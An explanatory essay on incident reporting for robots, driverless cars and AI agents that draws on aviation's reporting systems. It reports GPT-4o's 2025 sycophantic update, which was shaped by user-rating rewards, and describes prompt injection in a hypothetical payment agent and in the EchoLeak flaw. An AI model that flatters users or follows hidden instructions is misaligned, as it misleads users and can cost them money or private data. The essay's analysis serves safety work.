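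The state collects reports of immobilizations of driverless test cars. Each report gives the length of the stop, who or what moved the car, and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle, interfering with an emergency scene or standing on rail tracks. These reports are much closer to what paramedics care about than disengagement reports were. But they seem to be designed for cars that somebody had to move, so a car that holds up an ambulance for forty seconds and then drives off by itself may not appear in them.

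Companies also report crashes and their monthly miles in autonomous mode, so the DMV can calculate rates. They must file a report even when they have nothing to disclose, which lets the DMV tell a quiet month from a missing report. The duties depend on the permit type and whether the car needs a driver, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The state approved the rules on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), but most of the new monthly reporting starts 120 days after they take effect. It is too early to know whether the new measures predict crashes any better than the old one.

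### When users mislead and when they see further than tests

AI companies can collect far more feedback than carmakers, because users can rate an answer with one click. In one 2025 case, those ratings helped cause a fault. In another, users' complaints exposed faults that the company's tests had missed.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered its users, agreed with their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of why. In training, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce answers that score higher. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that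 the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released it. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that the release was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and restored the old version over the next day or so. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

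Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated and A/B tests overrule the testers. The A/B test was also a weaker check than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked and then asked other users whether they liked it. If liking an answer is a poor guide to whether it is good for the person, asking more people won't reveal that. OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). It has since promised to block a launch over behaviour problems even when the numbers look good.

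In early August 2025 some users began to report that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. The company couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the worse answers to three bugs. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a fault in a compiler, sometimes discarded the most likely next word.

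Anthropic's evaluations had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The routing bug was also rare at first, affecting 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions normally gives a score of 80%, and affected answers are right only 40% of the time. The bug would then lower the score by about 0.3 points, while chance moves it by more than a point from one run to the next. But the bad answers were concentrated in a few people's conversations, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. The share of requests affected rose after a routine change on 29 August and peaked at 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

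Users could tell that something was wrong but could not identify the problem. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports contradicted each other. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The most helpful reports described a specific change or gave an example. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on 17 September, about six weeks after the first bug appeared.

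Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on its live systems, but something similar happened the next spring. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes how three product changes, each affecting different users at different times, again looked like a vague general decline. One was a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session left idle for over an hour. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems at first. An unrelated change hid this bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The company credits the fixes to users who sent feedback or posted examples that engineers could reproduce, and it now wants more of its staff to use the public version.

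Ratings mislead when the person giving them enjoys the fault or can't see it. Flattery, for example, feels good at the time but does harm later, and an AI agent that finishes a job quickly by skipping a security check will probably get a thumbs-up. Users notice faults that tests miss when those faults spoil their own work, because they know what the system could do last week and use it on tasks that no test includes. A sentence about what changed gives an engineer more to investigate than a thumbs-up, which records only that someone liked an answer.

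### What a usable report contains

Suppose a firm lets an AI agent prepare payments. A supplier's email contains hidden text with a false account number, and the agent puts that number into a payment. A clerk notices and cancels it. If the clerk reports only that the agent got a payment wrong, the designer can do little with it. This report and the paramedic's should cover the same five things:

| | Delivery robot | Payment agent |
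| --- | --- | --- |
| Version | Software release on the robot that day | Model, agent software and their settings |
| Setting | Crossing outside an ambulance station, siren and flashing lights | The task, the email, and permission to prepare payments |
| Actions | Stopped halfway across and stayed there | Read the email, replaced the account number, prepared the payment |
| Intervention | The ambulance driver backed up and took another street | The clerk cancelled the payment |
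| Outcome | A delay of over forty seconds, patient unharmed | No money lost |

An operator's intervention is easy to leave out of a report, but without it a near miss can look like a success. For example, a payment agent's log might show only that the agent prepared a payment and that no money went missing.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a framework for the technical part of such a report. It starts from the possible causes and works back to the information needed to test them. Drawing on the study of human error in fields such as aviation, it divides causes into three groups. System factors come from how the designer built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and its scaffolding (the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors come from the particular use, such as an unclear task, a malicious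 web page or a tool with too many permissions. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. The paper treats these errors as descriptions of behaviour and does not assume that an agent thinks like a person.

In the payment case, the scaffolding may have failed to filter the email (a system factor). The email was malicious (a contextual factor), and the agent treated its hidden text as an instruction (an error of understanding). Each factor suggests a different fix, and different people can make them. The designer can improve the filter, and the firm can stop the agent from changing account numbers.

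To find out which causes applied, an investigator needs the agent's activity log, its documentation and details of its tools. The report itself should include the exact version, the tools and what they allowed the agent to do, and a log with sensitive parts removed. Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep the rest, including full logs and a record of recent changes, and give it to investigators on request. The log should include any written reasoning from the model, although this doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

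EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, shows what happens without these records. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway. An outsider therefore can't judge whether the fix dealt with the cause.

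A clerk can't be expected to know the model version or to copy out a log. A better form would attach an identifier and leave the clerk to describe the intervention and the outcome. OpenAI already lets users include a conversation's identifier with a complaint, which its staff can use to find the log. But the complaint has to arrive before the log is deleted. Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default when Ezell and colleagues wrote, so a clerk who discovered a false payment at the end of the quarter might find the log gone.

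### Why operators stop noticing

Operators can't report problems they don't notice. One reason they miss problems is what Kasneci and Kasneci call "calibration debt", in which people come to rely on a system more than they should. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. Even an operator who notices a problem may be unable to help, because intervention also takes information, time and authority, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes.

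People also get used to odd behaviour when nothing bad comes of it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up in 1986. Hot gas had damaged the seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Liu and colleagues surveyed roadside responders and found that nearly 30% of those in towing had a near miss every day, and over 40% of those in towing and in law enforcement saw near misses as a routine part of the job. Some in towing also worried about insurance and legal trouble, but people who think an event is normal have no reason to report it even when reporting is safe.

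Operators are better at reporting changes than constant faults. Anthropic's users complained because Claude's answers had got worse. If the same bugs had been there from the first day, many users would probably have assumed that Claude was meant to work that way. A new operator's first few weeks are valuable because the system's behaviour is still unfamiliar to them. A company could ask new supervisors to write down whatever surprises them about the robots before colleagues tell them that it is normal.

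It can also check whether experienced staff are still watching. Airports do this with software that occasionally inserts an image of a weapon into an X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener spots it. A robot company could occasionally show its supervisors a recording of a blocked ambulance, as long as it used a training screen or removed the recording before anyone called the emergency services.

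## What a count of reports can and cannot show

Suppose a robot company's supervisors sent in 10 reports of dangerous events last year and 15 this year. It is tempting to conclude that the robots have become more dangerous. But the number of reports is the product of four quantities, and only one of them describes how dangerous the robots are:

reports = exposure × event rate × chance of noticing × chance of reporting

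Exposure is the amount of use in which an event could have happened. Last year the fleet ran for 100,000 hours and had one dangerous event per 1,000 hours, or 100 events. Supervisors noticed half of them and reported a fifth of what they noticed:

100,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10

This year an update halved the event rate, and a shorter form persuaded supervisors to report three fifths of what they noticed:

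100,000 × 0.0005 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 15

Reports rose by 50% even though the danger had halved. A manager who relied on the count might withdraw an update that worked, or ask the supervisors why they were having so many problems, which would soon lead them to report fewer.

A company that knew the chance of a supervisor noticing an event and the chance of them then reporting it could work backwards from 10 reports to 100 events. The test recordings that check whether supervisors are still watching would also give it an estimate of the chance of noticing. The chance of reporting is harder to estimate, because the reports don't include events that someone noticed but kept quiet about.

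Johnson's *Motivations for Incident Reporting* gives figures for US railways from 1997 to 2000. Employees had 119 deaths and 33,738 reported injuries, or about 284 injuries per death. Contractors had 31 deaths and 1,466 reported injuries, or about 47 per death. Johnson offers two explanations: contractors may have more of the severe accidents, or they may be more reluctant to report injuries. Reluctance alone would explain the gap if contractors were about a sixth as likely as employees to report an injury. The figures can't show which explanation is right, and without the number of workers or hours worked, they can't show which group was at greater risk either.

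Companies also differ in how likely they are to learn of a car crash. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), makes companies report certain crashes involving automation. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA expects about 2,810 reports a year of the more serious crashes involving automated driving systems, such as robotaxis, and 3,704 for driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. Driver assistance is in millions of cars, so it seems to produce far fewer serious crashes per vehicle. But a robotaxi company monitors its fleet constantly, whereas a carmaker may not hear about a crash in a private car unless the owner tells it. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* says Ford learned of one fatal crash from a social media post after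 two weeks and of another from federal investigators after a month. A carmaker that improved its monitoring could therefore report more crashes even if its cars were no more dangerous.

### Estimating what nobody reported

A company can estimate how many events it missed if it has two independent sources. Suppose supervisors reported 40 events last month, software flagged 60, and 12 events appear in both lists. The software caught 12 of the supervisors' 40 events, or 30%. If it also catches 30% of all events, its 60 flags are 30% of the total, which gives

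40 × 60 ÷ 12 = 200

The two lists together contain 40 + 60 − 12 = 88 different events, which leaves 112 of the estimated 200 on neither list. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake from the share of tagged fish in a second catch. The estimate is rough because only 12 events appear on both lists, and the data are compatible with totals from about 140 to 300.

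The weak point is the assumption of independence. Supervisors and software may both catch conspicuous events, such as hard braking, and miss quiet ones, such as a robot waiting in the wrong place. The same 40 reports and 60 flags could then come from a much larger total:

| | Conspicuous events | Quiet events | All events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True number | 90 | 270 | 360 |
| Supervisors reported | 30 | 10 | 40 |
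| Software flagged | 33 | 27 | 60 |
| In both lists | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Two-source estimate | 90 | 270 | 200 |

Conspicuous events make up nearly all of the overlap, so the overall estimate is too low. The company thinks it missed 112 events when it missed 272. Estimating the two groups separately solves the problem here, but the figure for quiet events depends on a single match, and a second match would have halved that figure to 135.

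The estimate is too high when the sources tend to record different types of event, because few events then appear in both lists. It is also too high when an analyst doesn't recognise that two records describe the same event. Missing four of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 200 to 300. The method can't count a type of event that both sources always miss. In the invented ambulance case, the log recorded a correct stop and no supervisor was watching, so the company would have needed the ambulance service as a third source.

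NHTSA already checks companies' crash reports against police reports, news stories and complaints, so it has much of what it needs for such an estimate. News stories would be a poor second source, however, because companies have to report a qualifying crash even if they learn of it from the news. A news story can therefore put the same crash on both lists, which would inflate the overlap and make companies' reporting look more complete than it is. Police reports are probably better, although severe crashes are still more likely than minor ones to appear on both lists.

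### The denominator problem

To compare systems or years, an analyst has to divide the number of events by exposure. Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that for most uses of AI, nobody knows what to divide by. If reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting or reporting more failures, or companies may have deployed twice as many systems. Santoro calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. He thinks it "largely does not exist" for driverless cars, because regulators can see both crashes and miles.

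At the federal level in the US, companies don't have to report their mileage or even how many vehicles they run, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. IIHS searched the 2021 to 2024 crash reports for crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, and found 89 involving Waymo cars, 50 involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox. Zoox's count may be the lowest because its cars are the safest of the three or because they drove the fewest miles.

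In April 2026, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location. NHTSA declined in May, saying that its reporting order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and that it can ask for mileage during an investigation. This is a reasonable way to look for defects, but NHTSA could easily miss a gradual rise in one company's crash rate if it had no other reason to investigate. Mileage data are not especially hard to collect. MITRE (2025) pooled mileage from several manufacturers to study driver assistance, and its results were consistent with earlier research even though the manufacturers' reporting practices varied. California already collects monthly miles from the companies it regulates, so Santoro's claim is closer to true there.

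The federal order defines a crash for every company as any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death, which excludes near misses. But companies' reports still vary. IIHS found that "minor damage" could mean a scratched bumper in one report and something like a broken rear windshield in another. Companies have also sometimes confused driver assistance with automated driving on the form. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that since June 2025, companies no longer have to report most crashes in which another vehicle hits theirs and causes less than about $1,000 of damage. A fall in reports after that date may be due to the new rule.

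Tesla's robotaxis show how much these details can change a rate. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs divides roughly 500,000 miles by nine crashes in Austin between July and November 2025 and gets one crash per 55,000 miles. Human drivers have about one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, so Tesla's rate looks nine times as high. After allowing for crashes that people don't report, Jacobs puts the human figure at one per 200,000 miles, which makes Tesla's rate look less than four times as high.

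An analyst could instead remove Tesla's minor crashes. IIHS judged that only 22% of the driverless-car crashes in its sample were serious enough for a person to report. If the same share applied to Tesla, about two of its nine reported crashes were that serious. Human drivers would have about one such crash over the same distance, and at that rate chance alone would produce two or more about a quarter of the time. Tesla's true share is probably higher, because the IIHS sample predates the new damage threshold. Tesla's safety monitors may also have prevented other crashes. Tesla's cars may well crash more often than human drivers, but nine reports are too few to show by how much.

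The software may not have been driving when a reported crash happened. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, at least two of the crashes that Tesla has reported since July 2025 happened while a remote employee was steering. The federal order covers any crash in which the automation was on at some point in the previous 30 seconds, so the reports can include crashes under human control.

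Santoro is right that the problem is easier to solve for cars than for most AI. Every robotaxi records its miles, so regulators could solve most of the problem by requiring companies to disclose them. By contrast, nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI has influenced, although Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants.

Hospitals have several possible denominators. Suppose a hospital has 12 harmful events in a month. Its AI tools produced 600,000 outputs, clinicians responded to 20,000 AI recommendations, and the tools were active in 3,000 patient visits. The rate is then

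- 2 per 100,000 outputs
- 6 per 10,000 decisions
- 4 per 1,000 visits

If the vendor makes the software update its risk scores more often and the number of outputs triples, the rate per output falls by two thirds without making any patient safer. Counting visits avoids this, but treats a trivial use of AI the same as one that determined the treatment. Counting decisions seems the best of the three, because decisions are where AI can change a patient's care. Santoro thinks hospitals could count them with better logging, though most patient record systems don't yet flag them. Even then, the rate wouldn't show that AI caused the harm. Showing that would require a comparison with patients treated without AI. Santoro also wants separate rates by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because an acceptable average can hide a high rate in one group.

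Miles are not always the right denominator for cars either. The risk of blocking an ambulance depends on how often a car meets one. A fleet that moves from a quiet suburb to a hospital district will meet more ambulances without driving any further, so it could block more ambulances per mile even if its software hasn't got worse.

### What unrepresentative reports are good for

A single report can show that a failure exists and how it unfolded, even if the person who sent it is unusual. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* reproduces a report from a pilot who landed with the wheels up. The pilot was busy, didn't notice that the light confirming the wheels were down and locked was off, and couldn't hear the warning horn through new noise-cancelling headsets. Three people later tried the headsets on the ground and found that they masked the horn completely. This was clearly dangerous regardless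 of how many pilots owned such headsets, though that number would matter for deciding how urgently to act.

Several similar reports can also reveal an unexpected cluster. In 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars because faulty software caused them to hit chains, gates and other barriers, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Even a few such crashes are a warning, since a car should be able to avoid a closed gate. Other clusters are harder to recognise. If 30 of a company's 200 reports concern emergency vehicles, an analyst needs some idea of how many to expect before deciding whether 30 is unusual.

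### Disproportionality analysis

Doctors and patients report suspected side effects to drug regulators, but the regulators often don't know how many people took the drug or what share of side effects people reported. They therefore use disproportionality analysis, which compares the mix of reports for different drugs. If a side effect makes up a much larger share of the reports for one drug than for all the others, the regulator investigates.

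The same calculation works for robots. Suppose other companies' robots have produced 1,000 reports, of which 50 concern emergency vehicles:

| | Emergency vehicles | Everything else | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This company | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Other companies | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Emergency vehicles account for 15% of this company's reports and 5% of the others', so the proportional reporting ratio is

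(30 ÷ 200) ÷ (50 ÷ 1,000) = 3

Stephen Evans and colleagues suggested in 2001 looking more closely at a drug if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. This statistic measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and here it is about 27.

The method doesn't need exposure data, because exposure affects every kind of report equally. If the company ran twice as many robots, or its supervisors became twice as likely to report everything, it would have 60 reports about emergency vehicles out of 400, and the share would still be 15%.

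For the same reason, the method can't detect a company whose robots are worse at everything. If they had twice as many events of every kind, the ratio wouldn't change. The ratio can also rise when safety improves. If the company fixed its kerb stalls, its reports about everything except emergency vehicles might fall from 170 to 70. Emergency vehicles would then make up 30% of its reports and the ratio would double to 6, although its robots blocked no more ambulances than before.

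Publicity also distorts which problems people report. After a widely shared video of one company's robot blocking an ambulance, people may start to report every similar stop by that company's robots and ignore other problems. A high ratio may also reflect where the robots work. A heart drug gets many reports of heart attacks partly because its users have heart disease. Similarly, robots that deliver near hospitals will meet more ambulances.

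Another problem is that large companies dominate the comparison. Waymo accounted for more than half of the police-reportable crashes in IIHS's sample. If the largest robot company also had trouble with ambulances, the share among other companies might be 15% instead of 5%. The ratio would then be 1, and neither company would stand out.

An analyst who checks 50 companies for 40 kinds of event makes 2,000 comparisons, and some will look alarming by chance. A regulator that finds a high ratio should therefore read the reports and ask the company how often its robots met ambulances, so that the regulator can calculate a rate.

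## How aviation collects and uses reports

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington, flew into a Virginia mountain in cloud, killing all 92 people on board. The crew were still 44 nautical miles from the airport when a controller cleared them for the approach. They took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet at once. The controller expected them to stay at or above the minimum altitudes on their chart, which gave 3,400 feet for that area. The captain noticed the higher figure on the way down but decided it didn't apply to their route.

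Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and just missed the mountain. They reported it to a new programme inside United, and United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. Airlines then had no system for sharing such a warning, according to CALLBACK (2026), the newsletter of the NASA reporting system that grew out of the crash.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, also heard about United's near miss, according to *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (NASA's CALLBACK, 1996). Linda Connell, a former director of the reporting system, recalls in AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality* that the FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information. The accident investigators' findings, republished in NTSB (2022), list as a contributing factor that the FAA had known about the confusing terminology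 for several years without resolving it. The warning also failed to reach other airlines, but a reporting system can fix that much more easily than it can get a regulator to act.

### Why NASA receives the reports

The FAA started its own reporting programme in spring 1975 and promised not to punish people for most of what they reported. Connell says the programme received no reports in six months. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces the distrust of the FAA partly to its earlier study of near collisions, whose participants believed the agency had manipulated or left out their data. The pilots' union told the FAA that if it wanted a reporting system, someone else would have to receive the reports.

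NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976, with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) paying most of the cost. NASA already had researchers studying human error in the cockpit, and it had no power to punish pilots. To avoid conflicts of interest, it does not let the system's analysts work for the FAA or an airline.

Eisenbraun describes how aviation groups agreed to recommend the system only after the FAA had removed airlines' names and the make and model of aircraft from the database. Without those details, a designer could learn from the database that pilots were confusing two switches, but not in which model of aircraft.

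### One report from form to database

Suppose a pilot lands at Los Angeles in heavy rain and nearly turns off the runway onto closed pavement. She fills in NASA's reporting form, which takes about half an hour. She writes her name and contact details on a strip at the top and uses the rest to describe what happened and why.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen the report within five working days. They look for urgent hazards and combine reports of the same event into one record. If the report describes a crime or an accident, NASA sends it to the authorities with the reporter's name still attached. Otherwise an analyst may call the pilot to ask, for example, whether she could see the painted X that marks the pavement as closed. In 1979 analysts wanted to call back about 16% of reporters and reached about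 70% of those.

NASA then returns the strip to the pilot as proof that she reported, deletes anything else that could identify her, and eventually destroys the original report. If the report gets a full analysis, it goes into a public database, where the airport may appear as "ZZZ". According to AOPA, only about 7% of reports reached that stage in 2018. Analysts choose them because they are interesting, so they are even less representative than the reports NASA receives.

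The analysts can also alert whoever can fix the problem. The Los Angeles pilot is invented, but NASA did send an alert about closed pavement there in 2023. The airport replied that the markings met the standard but could be hard to see in bad weather, and that it would enlarge the X and move it closer to the runway edge.

NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert. NASA (2016) counted 2,212 alerts over ten years, of which 42% received replies. In NASA (2013), recipients reported acting because of the alert in 27% of replies. Together, these figures suggest that about one alert in nine led to a change that NASA heard about, though they may cover different years and some recipients may have acted without replying.

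The system receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or one alert for every 246 reports. In a 2025 filing, *Supporting Statement*, NASA expected to receive about 126,000 aviation reports a year and spend about $3 million processing them, or $24 each. About 85% of these reports are copies that airlines pass on from their own programmes, so most pilots need to write only one report.

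### What the protection covers

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two separate protections. The FAA will not use a report to NASA, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. The second protection applies when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way. It can still record the violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if all of these hold:

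- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person lacks the competence or qualifications to hold the licence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the person can prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have

Suppose a pilot misreads a chart and strays into restricted airspace, and the FAA sees this on radar. If he reports it on the eighth day, he keeps his licence and pays no fine, but the violation goes on his record. If he reports it on the twelfth day, the FAA can punish him using the radar data, but it still can't use his report. If he hits another aircraft, neither protection applies. The FAA's promise also doesn't bind his employer or anyone who sues him.

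At first, one report protected everyone involved in an incident from penalties, even those who hadn't sent it. In 1979 the head of the FAA proposed to end what he called "blanket immunity" because it got in the way of enforcement. Pilots' groups objected strongly, and a compromise kept the waiver but narrowed it. While directing the reporting system, Reynard argued in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the broader waiver would eventually have brought down the programme. He thought a reporting system might succeed without waiving penalties, but that it would still need a promise not to use the reports themselves for enforcement.

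Later experience mostly supports him. Reports rose from about 400 a month in the early days to about 8,800 a month in 2023, under the narrower terms, although airlines' copies account for much of the growth. AOPA also says that about 42% of reports don't involve breaking a rule, so many people must report for reasons other than avoiding punishment.

### Airline programmes and flight data

Many US airlines run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) under an agreement with the FAA and usually the employees' union. A committee with a member from each party reads the reports and agrees on how to respond. An employee who reports an honest mistake generally faces no FAA penalty. The airline can also make small changes that a national system would not address, such as rewriting one checklist.

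The airline also has reasons to withhold some reports. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on the case for confidential reporting, warns that fear of liability can distort what people say inside a company, and that managers may suppress information that makes the company look bad. If the airline doesn't share its reports, other airlines can't learn from them, as in 1974. The copies that airlines send to NASA are meant to prevent this.

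Small operators can join a shared programme. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports of 1,458 events in one such programme. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, and the foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) lists safer flying, seasonal variation and declining participation as possible reasons. The foundation can't tell these reasons apart without separate evidence of how often events happened.

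Flight-data monitoring gives airlines evidence to compare with pilots' reports. Airliners record hundreds of measurements, such as speed, height and control positions, and the airline's software searches every flight for values outside set limits, such as a speed 20 knots too high at 500 feet. The data cannot show whether the pilot was distracted, followed a late instruction from a controller or thought the speed was safe, so at many airlines a go-between trusted by the union can identify the crew and ask them. The go-between can also notice that the software has flagged 50 fast approaches at an airport where pilots have reported only two. EU rules require this monitoring for large airliners. In the US it is voluntary, and FAA rules bar the agency from using data from approved programmes against pilots except for criminal or deliberate acts.

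Pairing a human account with a machine record is probably the aviation practice best suited to autonomous systems. NASA's system cannot do this because it removes the date and flight number from each report, and engineers need those to match the report to a recording.

### Europe's mandatory system

EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, makes reporting compulsory for serious safety risks. Pilots, controllers, engineers and other listed staff must report specified kinds of event within 72 hours of becoming aware of them, unless exceptional circumstances prevent it. The specified events include many in which nobody is hurt. The employer then has 72 hours to pass the report to the authority.

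If the employer finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority its preliminary analysis within 30 days of the employee's report. It should send the final results as soon as they are available, and in principle within three months. If an employee reports on 4 June, the employer should therefore inform the authority by 7 June, send the preliminary analysis by 4 July and send the final results by 4 September. NASA's system has no comparable deadline for anyone outside it to explain or fix a problem.

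The regulation also protects people who report. Employers may not punish staff on the basis of their reports, and governments should not take action over unintentional violations that they learn about only from a report. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or an obvious and serious disregard of risk together with a profound failure of professional responsibility. National criminal law still applies, so a pilot can't be sure that a prosecutor won't see the report. Separate voluntary schemes collect reports of events that the mandatory list leaves out.

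### How reports reach the designer

A pilot's report rarely goes straight to the company that built the aircraft. Designers mostly learn about faults from airlines' maintenance departments, which send them broken parts and questions, and from their own investigations. The law then requires designers to report the faults to the regulator.

| Route | Who reports | Deadline | First recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
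| NASA's system | Anyone | None, but 10 days to qualify for the waiver | NASA |
| EU occurrence reporting | Listed staff, then their employer | 72 hours for each | Employer, then authority |
| US airline defect report | The airline | 96 hours after the 24-hour period in which the fault occurred | FAA |
| US manufacturer defect report | The holder of the design approval | 24 hours after determining that a reportable defect has occurred | FAA |

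The manufacturer's deadline starts when the company determines that a reportable defect has occurred, so a company that is slow to decide can report late and still meet the deadline. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* notes that manufacturers who fail to make a required report can't expect immunity by disclosing the failure later. This rule is stricter than the one for pilots, which makes sense because manufacturers know more about the design and the same defect may be in hundreds of aircraft.

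The FAA can respond with an airworthiness directive, but only if it finds that an unsafe condition exists and is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. The directive specifies what owners must inspect, repair or change and by when, and it is illegal to fly an aircraft that doesn't comply. The FAA usually asks for comments first, but in an emergency it can act within days. A manufacturer's own service bulletin is generally only a recommendation.

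The voluntary route to designers is much weaker. Manufacturers made up 35% of the recipients of NASA's alerts in 2007 (NASA, 2008), but they seem to answer few. An older edition of NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives an overall response rate of 35% for 2006, but 55% among recipients other than manufacturers. Between 2014 and 2023 NASA's staff ran about 230 database searches on request, one of them for an aircraft manufacturer. Manufacturers can search the public database themselves, so the single request doesn't prove a lack of interest, but most of the information that reaches them clearly comes through mandatory reports and directives.

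### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was a test of how well all these routes worked for a new piece of automation. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down repeatedly if that sensor was wrong. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flying from Bali to Jakarta encountered this fault. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. Indonesian investigators later found that the captain had recorded conflicting speed and altitude readings and a warning light in the maintenance log, but not the stall warning that shook his controls or the fact that the crew had switched off the motor. Mechanics worked on the parts associated with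 the problems he had recorded. The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft and crashed, killing 189 people.

This near-miss report omitted the intervention, like the payment agent's log that shows only that no money was lost. The captain was not entirely to blame for the omission, because he had never heard of MCAS and thought he was seeing a fault in a different system.

The FAA responded quickly, and by 7 November it had issued an emergency directive that gave airlines three days to add instructions to the flight manual. The instructions covered how to recognise the problem and switch off the motor, but didn't name MCAS. Boeing described the software to airlines a few days later and started to redesign it.

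US pilots were also reporting problems to NASA that November. In two reports, the nose of a MAX dipped just after the crew engaged the autopilot. In another, a captain called the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". After the second crash, news coverage presented these reports as missed warnings. MCAS probably didn't cause the nose dips, since it was designed to work only with the autopilot off. The captain was right about the manual, but by then Boeing and the FAA knew what it had left out. In late November, pilots at American Airlines also pressed Boeing's executives in person to act faster.

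In early December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its life, but the risk over a few months looked small. If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15 crashes are one per 9,600 aircraft-years. The fleet flew for roughly 110 aircraft-years between the two crashes, so on this estimate the chance of another crash in that time was about 1%. The FAA let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software.

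The estimate reportedly assumed that 99 crews in 100 would handle the fault correctly. The only evidence from service came from two crews, one of which had crashed while the other had needed a third pilot's help. If the assumption had been right, the chance of losing at least one of those two aircraft would have been about 2%. Neither crew had seen the new instructions, so the FAA could reasonably expect the next one to do better. But it had no data on how much better. It could have tested this by putting ordinary airline pilots in a simulator with the fault and all its misleading alarms.

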